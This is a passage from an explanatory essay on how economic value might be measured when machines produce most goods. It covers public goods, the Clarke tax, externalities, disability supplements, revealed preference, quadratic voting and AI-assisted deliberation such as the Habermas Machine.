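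These figures help show how much people benefit from free goods, but they are a poor guide to what to make next. A producer choosing between better maps and better email needs to know what each improvement is worth, and people may value maps highly but care little about a slight improvement to them. Researchers could instead ask how much money people would accept to go back to last year's version.

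If a good costs almost nothing to supply, the lack of a price does little harm, because nobody has to go without. The harm is greater when a service is free to users but expensive to run. If chatbots were free, for example, people would ask questions whose answers were worth less to them than the electricity used.

### What would still have a price

Budgets would still limit what people buy even if machines made nearly everything, because some goods, such as land in city centres, would stay scarce. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects human service and exclusivity to remain scarce too. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on services such as restaurant meals, teaching and care, where the person providing the service is part of what they are paying for. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall,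 but the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

People also pay more for exclusivity. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would not be able to get it. In another experiment, people bid 44 percent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy than when there were many, compared with 21 percent more for a print made with AI.

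A high price for an exclusive good can mislead producers. Suppose the only copy of a human-made print sells for 144. A producer who responds by making a thousand more will find that each is worth only 100, because the first buyer paid partly to be the only owner.

In an essay for Forethought, Philip Trammell doubts that human service will keep a large share of spending. Many other things will also be scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets. Human service also takes up customers' time, and they give up more by spending that time as machine-made alternatives improve. And inventors keep creating new products. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of the American soda market in 1940 and has under a fifth today, mainly because companies invented many other sodas.

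In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that people still spend almost nothing on human performers, despite being hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. But Imas's category also includes teachers, nurses and hotel staff, whose sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans. The dispute matters a great deal for wages but less for prices, because people still have to choose within a budget whether they spend their money on violin lessons or beaches.

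Paid human services would also restore some of the evidence lost when wages disappear. A violinist who will teach for 40 an hour but not for 30 shows roughly what her time is worth to her. But teaching 25 hours a month at 40 would double her income of 1,000, so incomes would no longer be equal.

Attention stays scarce even when goods are free. If a film and a concert are both free and each takes a whole evening, Ana gives up one to see the other, so her choice reveals more than a click does. But it doesn't show how many swims she would give up for a concert ticket. People can also spend many hours on things they wish did not exist.

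### Goods that people share

Some goods benefit everyone at once. Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* quotes Paul Samuelson's examples of an outdoor circus and national defence. In 1954 Samuelson explained why a market supplies too little of such goods.

*Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and that Ana and Ben each value at 100. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Ana pays for it alone, she loses 50 and Ben gains 100. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does. So neither pays, and an observer who looked only at purchases would conclude that nobody wanted a radio station.

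Samuelson's rule for the right amount is to add up what each unit is worth to everyone and keep building as long as the total exceeds the cost. Suppose a hectare of park costs 60, and Dina, Emil and Faye value each additional hectare as follows:

| | Dina | Emil | Faye | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hectare | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Second hectare | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Third hectare | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |

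They should have a two-hectare park, but none of them would pay for even one hectare alone. Selling tickets would raise some money but keep out people who value a visit at less than the ticket price, even when the park has room.

A government could instead ask people what the park is worth to them and tax them accordingly, but then they would have reason to understate its value. If the government asked without charging them, they would have reason to exaggerate, as Ana and Ben had with the theatre seat.

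In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a tax that gives people a reason to report their preferences honestly. Suppose the three would share the cost of the second hectare equally, at 20 each. Dina would then gain 20, Emil would break even and Faye would lose 10. The total is positive, so the government builds it. Without Dina the total would be −10, so her answer changes the decision, and she pays an extra tax of 10 for the loss she imposes on the others. This still leaves her 10 better off. If Faye falsely claimed a loss of 25, she could stop the project, but she would owe a tax of 20 to avoid a loss of 10.

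Clarke's tax fails when people coordinate. If Dina and Emil both claim a gain of 100, neither answer alone decides the outcome, so neither of them pays the extra tax. AI agents could make such deals easy. The tax is therefore most useful for small decisions among people who can't easily collude. For a national park or an army, a government will probably have to rely on surveys and votes.

### Side effects on other people

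When a factory pollutes the air, it harms people who have no part in its sales. In the energy example, a unit of A costs 2 to make. Suppose making each unit also does 0.50 of harm to the neighbours. The shop price is still 2, so people buy 75 units, including some that are worth less to them than the full cost of 2.50.

A tax of 0.50 on each unit of A would correct the price without the shops or the factory having to know how A affects lungs. If the government returns the revenue to everyone in equal payments, output of A falls to about 67 units and output of B rises from 150 to about 167.

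The government still has to find out that the harm is worth 0.50. Rents can help, because land will still have a price. If two flats are identical except that one is downwind of the factory and rents for 40 a month less, clean air is worth about 40 a month to tenants who are undecided between them. But rents reflect only the harm that tenants notice, and they reveal little about pollution that spreads worldwide.

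Some products harm people by being popular. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran experiments about social media with American college students, who had a financial incentive to answer carefully. Their summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, but would have paid an average of $24 to switch it off for everyone on campus, including themselves. Among all students, including those who did not use TikTok, the average payment to switch it off rose to $43.

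The most common reason was fear of missing out. Once everyone else is on TikTok, staying off it is unpleasant, so a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Someone looking only at TikTok's user numbers and the $55 valuation would conclude that people were glad it existed. A four-week break on one campus is different from abolishing a platform, and some students may just have wanted a rest. But many students wanted everyone to stop at once, and none of them could buy that. A tax might discourage use, and a campus vote could switch the platform off altogether.

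### Equal incomes and unequal needs

Suppose Emil spends 400 of his monthly 1,000 on a powered wheelchair and the equipment he needs to live at home, while Faye spends 400 on sailing. Both purchases influence producers equally, but Emil has less money to spend as he likes. If his wheelchair and her boat use the same scarce motors, Faye's demand can also raise the price of his wheelchair.

A supplement of 400 would restore Emil's influence over the supply of other goods. The government could give him the wheelchair instead, but with cash he could choose a cheaper chair and spend the difference on a helper. His choice would show producers which kind of support he values more. But cash can push up prices where few sellers compete, as it did in the remote Mexican villages.

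The philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested in 1981 that we set the size of supplements by asking what insurance people would buy if they all had the same income and did not know whether they would become disabled. If one person in 100 needs equipment that costs 400 a month, full cover costs each person 4 a month, and most people would probably buy it. They might refuse to pay 500 a month for a treatment that slightly improved a rare condition. This method connects needs to what people would give up, but someone has to estimate the answers, because nobody can buy insurance against a disability they were born with.

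Someone also has to decide who qualifies. Feeding America can estimate a region's need by counting its poor people, but no one can count a person's pain or exhaustion. Applicants have reason to exaggerate, and strict assessors turn away people who are telling the truth. British tribunals have for years overturned well over half of the decisions they hear on the main disability benefit. This overstates the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it shows that officials often get such judgments wrong.

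An AI assessor could read medical records and talk to applicants for as long as the applicants liked. It might apply the rules more consistently than human assessors do, but the rules would still have to specify whether loneliness counts as a need, and how much it counts. The best arrangement is probably a cash supplement with public rules and appeals decided by someone other than the agency that pays it. A planner that sets everyone's supplement would have reason to be strict whenever it had other uses for the resources.

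### Choices that people do not endorse

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen criticized economists for using a single ranking of a person's options to describe what the person chooses, what they prefer and what is good for them, although these can differ.

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If Ana donates to help stop torture because hearing about it makes her miserable, she acts from sympathy, partly for her own sake. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel worse but she donates because she thinks torture is wrong, she acts from commitment and may knowingly leave herself worse off. Her donation looks the same in both cases. Sen suggested that we also need to know how people rank their own preference rankings. For example, Ben might prefer betting to reading tonight but wish he preferred reading.

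Some economists defend choice as evidence by limiting what they claim it shows. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economics is about what people choose and was never meant to measure their happiness. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a person's ranking of options after considering everything that matters to them, including duty. On that view, if Ana goes to a friend's dull play out of loyalty, she prefers going. But we can infer her preference from her choice only if we also know what she believes. Someone who buys a useless medicine, for example, may want to get well and wrongly believe that the medicine will help.

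These replies work well for a theatre deciding how many seats to provide, because Ana wants a seat whatever her motive, but less well for a government deciding whether theatres improve people's lives. They also do not help when a person's choices conflict.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel addressed that problem in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They treat one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, regardless of the time of day or how the options are presented. If the choices conflict, they rank neither option above the other.

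Suppose that at night Ben would pay 20 a month to keep his betting app, but in the morning he would pay 15 a month to have it blocked. The app is worth anywhere from −15 to 20 to him, so the method can't be used to determine whether it should exist. At night he would pay 9 for a swim, and in the morning he would pay 11, so a swim that costs 4 to provide is worthwhile at either valuation. And if he always chooses better odds over worse ones, better odds are an improvement for him even if having the app is not.

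Bernheim and Rangel also allow choices to be discarded if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. American tourists in London sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. Betting is a harder case, because Ben knows what he is doing at night. If officials could discard any choice they thought unwise, the method would no longer depend on Ben's judgment. The same danger arises with choices that a seller has manipulated.

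A better remedy is to let people make binding choices in advance. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme, for example, lets people bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. If many of a betting company's customers sign up, that is evidence about their considered values that the company's sales figures don't provide. A planner or regulator could collect such evidence for many products without deciding for anyone what is good for them. But this evidence would miss people who have not noticed they have a problem, or who have grown used to it.

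What people want also depends on what producers have offered them. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, point out that supply may match demand because people have adjusted their wants to what the economy provides. If Ana's town had never had a theatre, she might want only swims, and the pool's sales would suggest she had everything she wanted. Cheap trial visits to other towns could show whether she would want anything else.

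### Votes and deliberation

Voting is the obvious way to decide about parks, pollution and the size of the transfer, because each decision applies to everyone. But an ordinary vote doesn't show how much people care. Suppose that closing a road to cars is worth 60 to Dina, while Emil and Faye would each lose 20. The three would reject the closure by two votes to one, even though Dina's gain exceeds the combined loss of 40.

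Quadratic voting lets people cast several votes on the same question, and the total cost in tokens is the square of the number of votes. One vote costs 1 token, two cost 4 and six cost 36. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people have reason to cast votes roughly in proportion to how much they care. If Dina casts six votes for the closure, and Emil and Faye cast two each against it, the closure passes by six to four.

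In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a version of quadratic voting, with 100 tokens each, to decide which of more than 100 bills to fund first. Tokens reveal how much people care about one question compared with the others on the ballot, but not how much they would give up in other goods, such as swims, for a quiet road. Votes bought with real money would show this. The usual objection, that the rich could buy more votes, would matter less if everyone lived on the same transfer, but it would still matter a great deal if the owners of the machines could spend their fortunes on votes.

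Quadratic voting has the same weakness as Clarke's tax. Dina's six votes cost 36 tokens, but if a friend who doesn't care about the road casts three of them for her, together they pay only 18. In a large electorate, one person's votes almost never decide the result, so people have little reason to think hard about how to use them and may vote based on a slogan.

Deliberation addresses that last problem. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters together in Texas for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79 to 40 percent. Opinions changed much less in a control group that did not attend.

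AI can make such discussions cheaper to run. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of a system they called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the best overall ranking. The members then criticised it, and the model revised it.

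More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and group members' views moved closer together. But the system did not check facts, and nothing depended on the outcome. People can also agree on a vague statement while wanting different things. If one company's model mediated every debate in a country, a small bias in its drafts could influence all of them.

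Deliberation shows what people think after hearing other views, which a purchase or a quick vote cannot do. It reveals little about trade-offs unless the participants face a budget. If they are asked whether they want cleaner air, better parks and more help for disabled people, they can say yes to everything. An assembly should therefore have to choose between packages that use the same amount of energy and land, and be told how many swims and theatre seats people would give up for each. Its advisers would need the prices of swims and theatre seats to work that out.
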